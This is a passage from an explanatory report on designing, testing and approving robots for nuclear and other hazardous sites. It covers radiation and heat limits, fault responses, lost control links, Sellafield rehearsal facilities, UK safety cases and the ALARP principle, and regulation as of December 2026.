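Lithium-ion batteries usually have an operating limit of about 60°C. Well above that, a cell can start to heat itself and catch fire. Motors weaken as their magnets get hot, and the insulation on their windings breaks down sooner. Many computers slow down to avoid overheating. If this delays recognition of a person by 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another 40 centimetres before it starts to brake.

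Heat also adds noise to camera images, and smoke blocks both cameras and laser sensors. A chapter by Weidong Wang and colleagues in *Robots Operating in Hazardous Environments* (Canbolat, 2017) mentions a system that combines thermal cameras with radar to find objects in zero-visibility smoke.

Wang and colleagues say firefighting robots usually work at 80 to 200°C. They also mention an indoor firefighting robot, proposed by Ajala, that can climb stairs and has several layers of insulation. Its stated limit is 700°C for up to 60 minutes, but that figure is for a proposed design, and the chapter reports no fires that the robot has fought.

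A rough calculation shows how demanding that limit is. Suppose the robot starts at 20°C and its battery must stay below 60°C. In surroundings at 700°C, which are 680°C hotter than the robot at the start, the inside can warm by only 40°C in an hour. The same insulation would protect the battery for about four hours at 200°C, so a temperature limit is of little use unless it specifies a time. The calculation leaves out heat from the robot's own motors and computer, which the insulation would trap inside.

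Heat is in some ways easier to manage than radiation, because a thermometer inside the robot shows the limit approaching, and a robot that leaves in time cools down, usually with little lasting harm. The UP Core boards gave no such warning under radiation, and radiation damage remains after the robot leaves the area.

### How the hazard weakens the evidence

Engineers can reproduce some hazards in a test. Wang and colleagues had to show that their coal mine rescue robot would not ignite the gas around it. Testers filled the robot with methane, put it in a room full of flammable gas and lit the methane inside the robot. The casing held and stayed undamaged.

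Radiation is harder to reproduce because a mock-up that contained it would be nearly as dangerous as the site. Engineers therefore tend to test the whole robot in a mock-up without radiation and its parts in an irradiation chamber. Neither test shows whether the robot can still find its way out when radiation is speckling its camera image and degrading its computer. Boston Dynamics did irradiate a complete Spot robot, but only to less than 1/25 of the dose that the UP Core boards survived.

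Irradiation tests can also reproduce a long exposure in a short time. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes beam tests that represent more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation on the ground, far more than missions could provide. But a high dose rate can distort results for gradual damage. West's boards received their dose in 3 to 14 minutes, at 5,000 to 20,000 times the rate in the waste-store example, and West and colleagues warn that the boards may behave differently at much lower rates.

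A record of failure-free missions is even less informative here, because a robot has absorbed 200 times as much radiation after mission 200 as after mission 1. At 0.5 grays a day, an unshielded UP Core might complete 200 daily missions without failing, and the usual statistical rule would then put its failure rate at no more than 1.5% per mission. But if the laboratory results hold at this dose rate, all five tested boards would have failed between day 206 and day 234.

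Duplicate parts help less than they seem to, for the same reason. Two UP Cores in one robot absorb almost the same dose, and the toughest of the five boards survived only 14 grays more than the weakest. At 10 grays an hour, the spare might therefore add less than an hour and a half. Comparing the outputs of two computers is much more useful against bit errors, which are unlikely to affect both in the same way. It wouldn't help with a noisy picture from a shared camera, which would cause errors in both, like the dirty lens.

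When a robot fails in a hazardous area, the evidence may stay there with it. West and colleagues traced the fault in their boards because they could test the boards on a bench and vary the voltage. If a robot fails in a reactor, its owner may have only the last messages it sent, which look much the same whether the power circuit failed or the robot drove into a hole. Even in a laboratory, records can be missing when they are most needed. Memon and colleagues kept the network's answers for only 62 of 92 batches. In the last run, every completed batch without answers also had a report of a memory error corrected by the hardware.

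A robot working in radiation or extreme heat should transmit its radiation dose, temperatures, voltages and recent decisions while it works. The white paper asks developers to record how long each part should last under given radiation, so that a runtime monitor can compare the robot's exposure with those figures. It also suggests running a monitor on separate hardware from the part it checks. At high dose rates, that hardware should ideally also be a more radiation-resistant type of component, or it will wear out at about the same time as the part.

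Simulation can still find many ordinary faults. The white paper cites a study of 33 bugs from a robot's field test, and even a crude simulation could reproduce all but one. But those researchers already knew which bugs to look for. A simulation won't show a circuit failing at 111 grays unless someone has measured that dose and included it in the model.

### Rehearsal at Sellafield

In August 2026, engineers near Sellafield gained a room for rehearsing work in restricted areas. *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes the room, which has a 360-degree display and holds up to ten people. The engineering company AtkinsRéalis developed it with Sellafield Ltd and the display company Igloo Vision at RAICo1, a robotics centre in Whitehaven. A team can walk its planned route virtually while robots on the site send live pictures of the conditions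 there.

The live pictures can show the team what has changed since the last survey, such as a trolley left in the aisle, before anyone goes in. Planners, robot operators and maintenance staff can also look at the same view and notice, for example, that the robot would block the only exit for the people working behind it.

The developers expect the new room to cut the time that workers spend in hazardous areas by up to 40%. To check this forecast, Sellafield would have to compare similar jobs done with and without rehearsal, and count the time of everyone involved, including the people who install and clean the robots.

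A display can't reproduce a slipping wheel, a stiff door or a camera that deteriorates as the radiation dose builds up. RAICo1 also has physical test areas, such as gloveboxes and water tanks like those at Sellafield, where operators can practise handling some of these problems. A team could make its rehearsals more demanding by adding noise to the robot's camera feed, or by cutting it off halfway along the route and asking each person what to do next. Rehearsals should also include the preparation, because the pipe mix-up at Fukushima began at that stage.

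### When is it safe to stop?

A factory arm is usually safe once it stops, because people can cut the power, open the gate and repair it. A robot that stops inside a reactor keeps absorbing radiation and may block the route for the next robot. Its battery also runs down, and eventually it can't move even if somebody fixes the original problem. Luckcuck and Farrell (2020) report in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* that participants in workshops with Britain's nuclear regulator recognised that a robot's failure can mean sending a person back into the hazardous area.

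This happened on a large scale at Chernobyl in 1986. The explosion had thrown nuclear fuel and graphite onto the roofs around the destroyed reactor. The Soviet authorities tried to clear the roofs with remote-controlled machines, some of which used technology from lunar rovers, but several got stuck in the debris or stopped working. The authorities then sent in several thousand soldiers with shovels, most of them for a few minutes at a time or less. Wang and colleagues, in Canbolat's book, say that the robots at Chernobyl achieved almost nothing because of the high dose rate. Tougher electronics would have solved only part of the problem, because they would not have freed the machines stuck in debris.

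The designers of a robot for such a place therefore have to compare stopping with the alternatives.

| Response | When it suits | How it can make things worse | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is stable, the dose rate is low and the route stays clear | The robot absorbs more dose, blocks the way or runs out of power | The robot can do it alone, but nobody can restart it |
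| Return | The way back is open, and enough battery and dose budget remain | The robot may spread contamination or navigate with a faulty sensor | Possible only if the robot can find its own way |
| Continue with reduced function | The fault affects only part of the job | The fault may be more serious than it seems | The robot needs limits that people set beforehand |
| Hand over to remote control | The link and the picture are good, and a practised driver is ready | The driver may misjudge a noisy or delayed picture | Impossible |

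The best response to a fault can change during a mission. In the dose-budget example, the robot must start back by the end of the fourth hour. If a fault occurs after two hours, the robot can stop and wait up to two hours for its supervisor to decide what to do. If the fault occurs after three hours and fifty minutes, the robot can wait only ten minutes before it starts using the dose it needs for the return. A fixed rule such as "stop and call for help" would therefore be right early in this mission but wrong towards the end.

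Wang and colleagues warn that a robot that has worked among hazardous substances can spread contamination as it moves. If the waste-store robot has driven through a leak, its whole route back may need cleaning. It may be better for the robot to stop at a marked place near the exit, where a crew can reach it without entering the store and wrap it before moving it. Cleaning can damage sensitive parts, so the robot needs a check before its next round. Drones don't touch the floor, but The Robot Report's *Spot goes to work on the decommissioning team at Fukushima plant* points out that their rotors can stir up contaminated dust.

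A robot can reasonably continue with reduced function if it can isolate the faulty part. For example, if the network that checks barrels fails its test, the robot could still photograph the remaining barrels and leave the labelling to a person. But it shouldn't continue at normal speed if the same computer also runs the obstacle-detection network, because the fault may have affected that network too.

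The white paper recommends that designers specify a fallback task or a safe state for each task that could fail partway through. It also suggests a buffer zone in front of physical barriers, where software stops the robot from driving forward. Without one, the robot may get stuck against the barrier and need a person to free it.

### After the link fails

The white paper recommends keeping remote control as a backup for an autonomous robot. It treats the control link as part of the system, so developers have to show that the link is adequately safe too. Thick walls and steel weaken radio signals, and radiation can damage the receiver. According to The Debrief, operators currently control robots in failed reactors by cable for this reason.

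A cable can snag, and it limits how many robots can work in one place. In 2011, a Japanese robot called Quince measured radiation inside the reactor buildings at Fukushima, but that October its communication cable failed inside Unit 2 and it never came out. The hardened Wi-Fi receiver could replace the cable, but radio waves still would not pass through a metre of concrete. The robot would also need an equally tough transmitter to send pictures back.

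The robot therefore needs instructions for what to do if it loses the link. It could wait for a minute in case the link recovers, then retrace its path to the last place where it had a signal, and continue to the exit if the signal is still missing. This only works if the fault that cut the link hasn't also affected navigation, as a computer crash would.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a case study of ASUMI, a project to develop a drone for inspecting underground mines. Satellite navigation doesn't work underground, and the drone may lose its signal. It can't just stop, because hovering drains the battery and landing immediately might leave it in water or in somebody's way. The project therefore focused on a function that lets the drone retrace its path and land safely after a failure.

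The hazards the developers list for the flight home include flying too close to a surface, hitting mine equipment and damaging the drone. In the worst case, the drone could cause a fire or an explosion, so a collision where there might be flammable gas could do far more harm than losing the drone. The developers derived safety requirements from these hazards and analysed which failures could occur together. They tested the function in a laboratory and in a simulation of a mine with obstacles, including people. The case study gives no count of successful returns, so it is more useful for deciding what an assessor should ask for than for judging how reliable the function is.

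If the robot can't get out alone, its owner needs a way to remove it without relying on its computer. A second robot could pull it out by a towing point if its wheels turn freely without power. Brakes that lock when the power fails hold a robot safely on a ramp, but they make it much harder to tow. An assessor should ask to see the operators recover a switched-off robot from the narrowest part of a mock-up.

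Sometimes the owner should leave a failed robot where it is. The white paper allows for disposing of a robot whole, and recovering a £150 computer does not justify exposing a person to radiation. But the robot's battery may still leak or catch fire, so before the first mission the owner has to decide where a failed robot could safely remain, and use the robot only in those places.

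## How is a robot for a hazardous site designed and approved?

In the United Kingdom, the company that holds a nuclear site's licence has to make a safety case for a particular robot doing a particular job there. No single certificate allows a robot to work at every nuclear site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can inspect the safety case and, for more serious changes to a site, refuse permission. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, worked out such a case for an imaginary robot, with comments from ONR and Sellafield Ltd.

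### A safety case for a robot in a pond

The imaginary robot is a small autonomous boat, loosely based on a real one called Lilypad. It surveys a pond more than 10 metres deep that holds used reactor fuel. The safety case breaks the overall claim, that the boat is adequately safe for this survey, into smaller claims that each need evidence. Because the boat doesn't exist, some of the evidence is only a placeholder.

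A real site would first have to decide whether to use a robot at all, by comparing an autonomous boat with alternatives such as a remotely driven boat or a person with a camera on a pole. Anderson and Dennis assume this comparison has already favoured the autonomous boat. They would let a site argue that the long-term benefits of trying a prototype outweigh its immediate disadvantages. That argument could justify almost any trial, so an assessor should ask what the benefits are and who will receive them.

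The site then looks for hazards at every stage, from installing the boat to disposing of it. The hazards depend on the pond and the task as well as the boat, so a general analysis of the boat isn't enough. The propellers could splash contaminated water, the boat could fail completely and be impossible to retrieve, or it could ignite hydrogen at the surface. It could also hit the pond's structure or contents, and this is the only hazard that Anderson and Dennis follow through to a solution.

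The estimated radiation dose from a collision is less than 2 millisieverts, based on experience of such ponds. For comparison, the average UK resident receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, and the legal limit for radiation workers is 20 a year. The estimated dose determines how reliable the protection has to be. If a collision could break open a container of fuel, the same boat would need much stronger evidence of reliability.

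### As low as reasonably practicable

UK law requires a site to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The site must adopt a safety measure unless its cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Some risks are so high that they are acceptable only in exceptional circumstances.

If collisions by the waste-store robot would cost £500 a year on average, including repairs and a value for the workers' radiation dose, bumper switches that prevent nine out of ten collisions would save £4,500 over ten years. If the switches cost £2,000, the site has to fit them. The remaining collisions would cost £500 over ten years, so even if the site had to spend up to ten times the benefit, it would not have to buy a £100,000 system that steers round obstacles. It might still want the system because the robot would get more work done.

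Sites usually avoid this calculation by following "relevant good practice", meaning established standards and methods. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, mentions a new ONR policy that lets inspectors draw on sources ranging from official codes to international practice. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes British regulators who found only "limited established relevant good practice" for AI, so a site that wants to rely on AI has to make more of the argument itself.

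### Whiskers or verified rules

Anderson and Dennis propose two ways to protect the pond from collisions. In Method 1, flexible whiskers stick out all round the boat. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The method is a guard because it works independently of the boat's control system and needs no software.

Engineers can use the failure rates of the guard's few simple parts to calculate how often it will fail, and they can test it by bending each whisker. But a boat without power keeps drifting. If it is moving at 0.3 metres per second and slows steadily to a stop over two seconds, it drifts 30 centimetres, so the whiskers have to be longer than that or the boat has to go more slowly. The ordinary navigation software must also keep the boat from touching things too often. Otherwise the switches will wear out,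 or an operator tired of the stops may disable them.

In Method 2, the boat steers away before it touches anything. Obstacles are detected by a neural network that processes camera images and by a separate ultrasonic or laser sensor. If either detects one, a controller uses written rules to choose how to avoid it. Engineers would use formal verification to prove that the rules produce the right choice. A timer would stop the boat if the controller reacted too late.

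Anderson and Dennis make no safety claim for the neural network. If the sensor misses 1 obstacle in 100, the safety case has to use that figure, even if the network would catch most of what the sensor misses. The network can add warnings, including false ones, but can't cancel a warning from the sensor. False alarms may be more dangerous here than in Method 1, because a boat that swerves for no reason may hit something, while one that stops usually just loses time.

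Anderson and Dennis were "reasonably certain" that a site could use Method 1 at once. They thought Method 2 itself was largely ready, but it had to wait for better tools. Its rules would run in MCAPL, an academic system based on the Java programming language, whereas a safety engineer would want a language and operating system designed for safety-critical work with strict deadlines. Anderson and Dennis also knew of no tool that could check the actual program against time limits.

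Dennis and two colleagues have since put part of Method 2 on a real robot, the waste-store robot in *Safe-ROS*, whose verified safety program stops it near obstacles. But the program still uses MCAPL, the proof still contains no deadline, and the operating system has no safety certification. The program only stops the robot, so it combines the verified rules of Method 2 with the simple response of Method 1. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) relies on the same academic tools.

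Progress on the tools may come from elsewhere. *SETSS2025 RoboSim Tutorial* shows how to use a model of a robot to generate software for a commercial safety computer that already has a high-level safety certificate. Its example is a firefighting drone, so a nuclear site would still need its own evidence. In June 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still listed acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem. Method 2 therefore has a partial laboratory prototype, but a site that needs a safety case now would still be wise to choose Method 1.

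### Handing over control in stages

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 white paper by ONR staff and university researchers, adds to existing standards but is not law. One set of principles covers all robots in hazardous places, a second covers robots under human control, and a third covers autonomous robots. An autonomous robot should meet all three sets.

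A human-controlled robot should do its task at least as safely as a trained person would. Its workplace needs safety measures like those for human workers, adjusted for the robot's speed, reach and strength. Developers should most rigorously check the parts that matter most for safety, such as a speed limiter. They should also test whether operators are competent with the controls and confident in them. If the robot replaces an older system, they should confirm that the old safety measures still work.

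The strictest principle is that people may go near a robot only after its developers have shown that it cannot harm them "under any circumstance", including a failure. Few robots strong enough to be useful could literally meet this standard. Site staff can come close by cutting the power before anyone enters, though an unpowered robot can still roll down a ramp.

The white paper adds principles for how autonomous robots make decisions. Developers should define each task, including what must be true before it starts and after it ends, and start by copying how people already do it safely. They should use opaque machine learning only where necessary, and place a simpler program that can be checked between the learned component and the motors. The robot should also check whether its map still matches its surroundings. Existing physical barriers should stay in place at first, in case all the software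 fails.

The recommended approach is to start with remote control and hand over a few tasks or decisions to software at a time. In the waste store, the operator might first drive the robot by hand while the site records how they pass a leaning barrel. The software could then suggest a path while the operator still drives. Later, it could drive the robot between approved points, and eventually do a whole round alone. At each stage, engineers only have to check a small change, and they can compare the software's choices with the recorded ones before it controls the motors. Operators also have time to decide whether they trust the software.

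The early stages of gradual delegation provide little evidence about the later ones. An operator who corrects every bad suggestion can make the software look safer than it would be without the operator. Engineers should therefore count corrections as well as accidents.

Remote control remains as a backup in case the autonomous software fails. The site therefore has to keep paying for the control link and for operators who practise driving, which reduces the savings from autonomy.

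### York's eight stages

The University of York's method for building a safety case applies to any autonomous system in a complex environment, from a delivery robot to an insulin pump. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's eight stages, which developers repeat as they learn more about the design. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the last stage.

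| Stage | What developers have to show | Example from the waste store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | They have described where and when the robot will act autonomously | Dry floor, mapped aisles, nobody else present |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | They have found the decisions that could cause harm | A barrel leans into the aisle and the robot keeps going |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The rules for the whole robot deal with those scenarios | The robot keeps 30 centimetres from barrels, and slows down if a sensor fails |
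| 4. Safety requirements | The requirements for each part preserve the purpose of those rules | The laser detects the barrel early enough for the brakes to work |
| 5. Design | The design can meet the requirements, and an independent person has reviewed it | Bumper switches work separately from the main computer |
| 6. Hazardous failures | They have found and dealt with dangers that the design itself creates | The laser misses a barrel wrapped in clear plastic |
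| 7. Operation outside the context | The robot stays safe when conditions no longer match stage 1 | Water covers part of the floor |
| 8. Verification | Tests, simulations or proofs show that the robot meets its requirements | Engineers place barrels in its way |

In stage 2, analysts compare the real situation with the robot's internal model of it, and consider every action the robot could take. If a barrel blocks the aisle and the robot has detected it, the robot can carry on, slow down, change its path or stop. If the robot hasn't detected the barrel, it won't change its path to avoid it. The analysts also have to consider harm from the cautious actions, since a robot that stops may block someone's way.

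Stage 7 deals with a common gap in safety cases. Tests in a dry store provide little evidence that a robot is safe in a flooded one, and the robot might not detect that the floor is wet. Its developers therefore have to define "dry floor" by something the robot can measure, such as moisture or wheel slip. They then check whether the robot detects the limit of its permitted conditions as it approaches and crosses it, and again on the way back. It may detect the limit too late or in the wrong place. At the edge of a puddle, it might also switch in and out of autonomous mode every few seconds. To prevent this, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that each time the robot detects it has left its permitted conditions, it should be treated as outside them for a minimum time.

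The robot can be autonomous or under human control, and inside or outside its permitted conditions. The developers also list the possible changes between these four states. The robot might leave its permitted conditions while still driving itself, for example if water spreads under it, but it should never start driving itself when it is already outside them.

Finally, they choose the response with the least risk, such as backing out of the water. The robot could also hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from a self-driving car. This delay is another reason for the waste-store robot to stop or retreat before it calls its supervisor.

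Stage 7 can't cover conditions that nobody thought of, such as smoke. A simple guard such as a bumper switch is useful because it still works in smoke.

The York guidance covers only the development of a single robot before use, and it leaves others to define "sufficiently safe". At a UK nuclear site, the ALARP requirement would provide much of that definition. The site would still need a system for managing updates and repairs once the robot was in use.

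### Rules and regulators in December 2026

ONR's policy paper on regulating AI (2024) set no separate safety standard for it. ONR sets goals rather than prescribing technologies, so AI has to meet the same principles as any other technology. ONR's guide to safety systems defines a safety system as one that responds to a fault to protect against radiological harm, and notes that this definition implies no particular standard of reliability. Whiskers and verified software could both qualify as safety systems, but each would need enough evidence for the job it does.

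In a seven-month project, regulators and companies explored how to assure AI that interprets images or classifies data (ONR, 2026). Both functions would be useful for finding damaged barrels. However, the project report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, states that it is not a formal regulatory position. Separate research for ONR (2026), supported by the consultancy Adelard, proposes a route map for regulating AI and compares a system's risk with its autonomy and the consequences of failure.

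The wider UK rules are also changing. A government taskforce found that nuclear regulation involved more process than the risks justified (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). The government accepted all 47 of its recommendations in March 2026, but Wangmo reports that a think tank found significant progress on only 10 of them by the end of September. ONR is also revising the Safety Assessment Principles that its inspectors use, and expected to publish the final version in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). Anderson and Dennis's safety case uses the 2014 edition, so anyone who adapts it should check it against the new one.

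The nuclear regulators of the UK, the United States and Canada have also published a joint paper on AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the paper discusses how to manage AI based on its autonomy and the consequences of failure. It offers principles to consider and doesn't replace any country's approval process. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators as seeing a benefit in AI that developers can retrain dynamically as new information arrives. However, the 2021 white paper advises against robots that keep learning after deployment unless absolutely necessary. A site could reconcile the two by retraining a copy of the AI and testing it before installing it.

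In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of autonomy, from AI that informs a human decision to AI that decides without human intervention, but it doesn't set approval rules. The Department of Energy, not the commission, oversees nuclear safety at many former weapons sites, such as Hanford. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that countries can adopt, but it doesn't approve individual robots. The IAEA's definition of a safety system covers only reactors, so the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prefers its own broader definition for places such as waste stores.

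Outside the nuclear industry, three other sets of rules affect robot makers.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the workplaces around them | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU, including autonomous mobile machines | Due to apply from 20 January 2027; the older Machinery Directive applies until then |
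| EU AI Act, human-oversight duty | High-risk AI systems | Not yet in application for AI in machinery |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 brings the rules for people and robots that share a workspace into the main standard and adds cybersecurity requirements. It is most useful for robot arms and doesn't apply to underwater robots. Its part on robot applications doesn't cover hazards specific to nuclear environments or to robots on mobile platforms. A nuclear site can use the standard for the ordinary mechanical hazards of an arm, but needs other evidence about radiation and the movement of a mobile platform.

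The EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess any component that performs a safety function, uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour. A simple component such as a whisker switch would not trigger this requirement. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must also let a supervisor receive information from a distance and stop the machine or bring it to a safe state. The Regulation excludes machines for nuclear installations if complying with it could undermine nuclear safety.

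The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The degree of oversight depends on the risk, the autonomy and the setting, so the duty doesn't ban every robot that works alone. Whether a supervisor could oversee a robot effectively in practice depends on the time available and the other conditions discussed earlier. The 2024 text applies the duty to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. On either date, the duty doesn't yet bind the maker of such a robot, who should check the Act for amendments before planning around it.

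Neither EU law governs the use of a robot at a waste store in England, but a manufacturer selling the same robot in the EU must comply with whichever of them apply.

### Should only simple guards count?

The nuclear operators at the workshop Luckcuck reported on mostly made no safety claims for software and assumed it would fail. Many people in the industry thought safety had to be hardwired. There was also a perception that operators didn't want autonomy and that ONR would not readily permit it, and this apparent stand-off had delayed even semi-autonomous robots.

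Critics of this approach point out that a crude guard has drawbacks. Anderson and Dennis acknowledge that Method 1 doesn't deliver all the benefits of autonomy. Suppose an unguarded robot collides with something on 1 round in 1,000, and each collision exposes workers to a total of 2 millisieverts, an average of 0.002 millisieverts per round. A guard prevents all these collisions but strands the robot on 1 round in 100, and each retrieval exposes workers to a total of 0.3 millisieverts, an average of 0.003 millisieverts per round. The guard has therefore increased the workers' average dose by half.

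A switch that lets the operator restore power for a slow reverse might prevent most of these retrievals without AI. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, from the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, describes a more general approach. Many existing monitors can only take drastic action, such as cutting the power permanently. The laboratory's method helps engineers choose temporary interventions and check that the robot can still do its job. For example, a mobile robot must always be able to reach a state in which it can move again.

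A safety claim has to rest on what engineers can show, such as how often the software will miss a fuel container, and not on a general belief that the software is better than a human driver. Taylor and Benjumea, in *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, say the use of AI in the nuclear industry is limited because no one can show that AI is safe for particular operations. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022), in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, consider strong verification essential for a robot's high-level choices, but accept that it may be impossible for low-level ones such as classifying an image.

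Crediting only the guard also sacrifices less than the critics suggest, because the boat can still use its neural network to plan routes and avoid obstacles. The safety case must still hold if the network fails. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* likewise recommends proven technologies for a nuclear robot, and a safety case that makes claims only about the autonomous parts.

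The critics have a stronger case when no simple guard can deal with the hazard. A drone can't safely cut its power in mid-air, and a switch can't detect whether a barrel is cracked or just rusty. For such hazards, the site has to find evidence that the software is safe, rely on a person or give up the task. If the site refuses to consider any evidence about the software, workers could remain in a dangerous place, and the site should count their exposure when it compares the options.

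Regulators could reasonably accept modest claims for software before ambitious ones. About 30 successes in a row support a claim that a protection works at least 9 times out of 10, by the rule for failure-free trials given earlier. Engineers could stage 30 near-collisions in a few days, but they would have to vary the obstacles, lighting and approach as the real site would. That claim might be enough for software that steers the robot away from obstacles, if a collision would cause only a small dose and a guard is also in place. A much stronger claim would take far too many trials, so engineers who need one should look for a simpler protection first.
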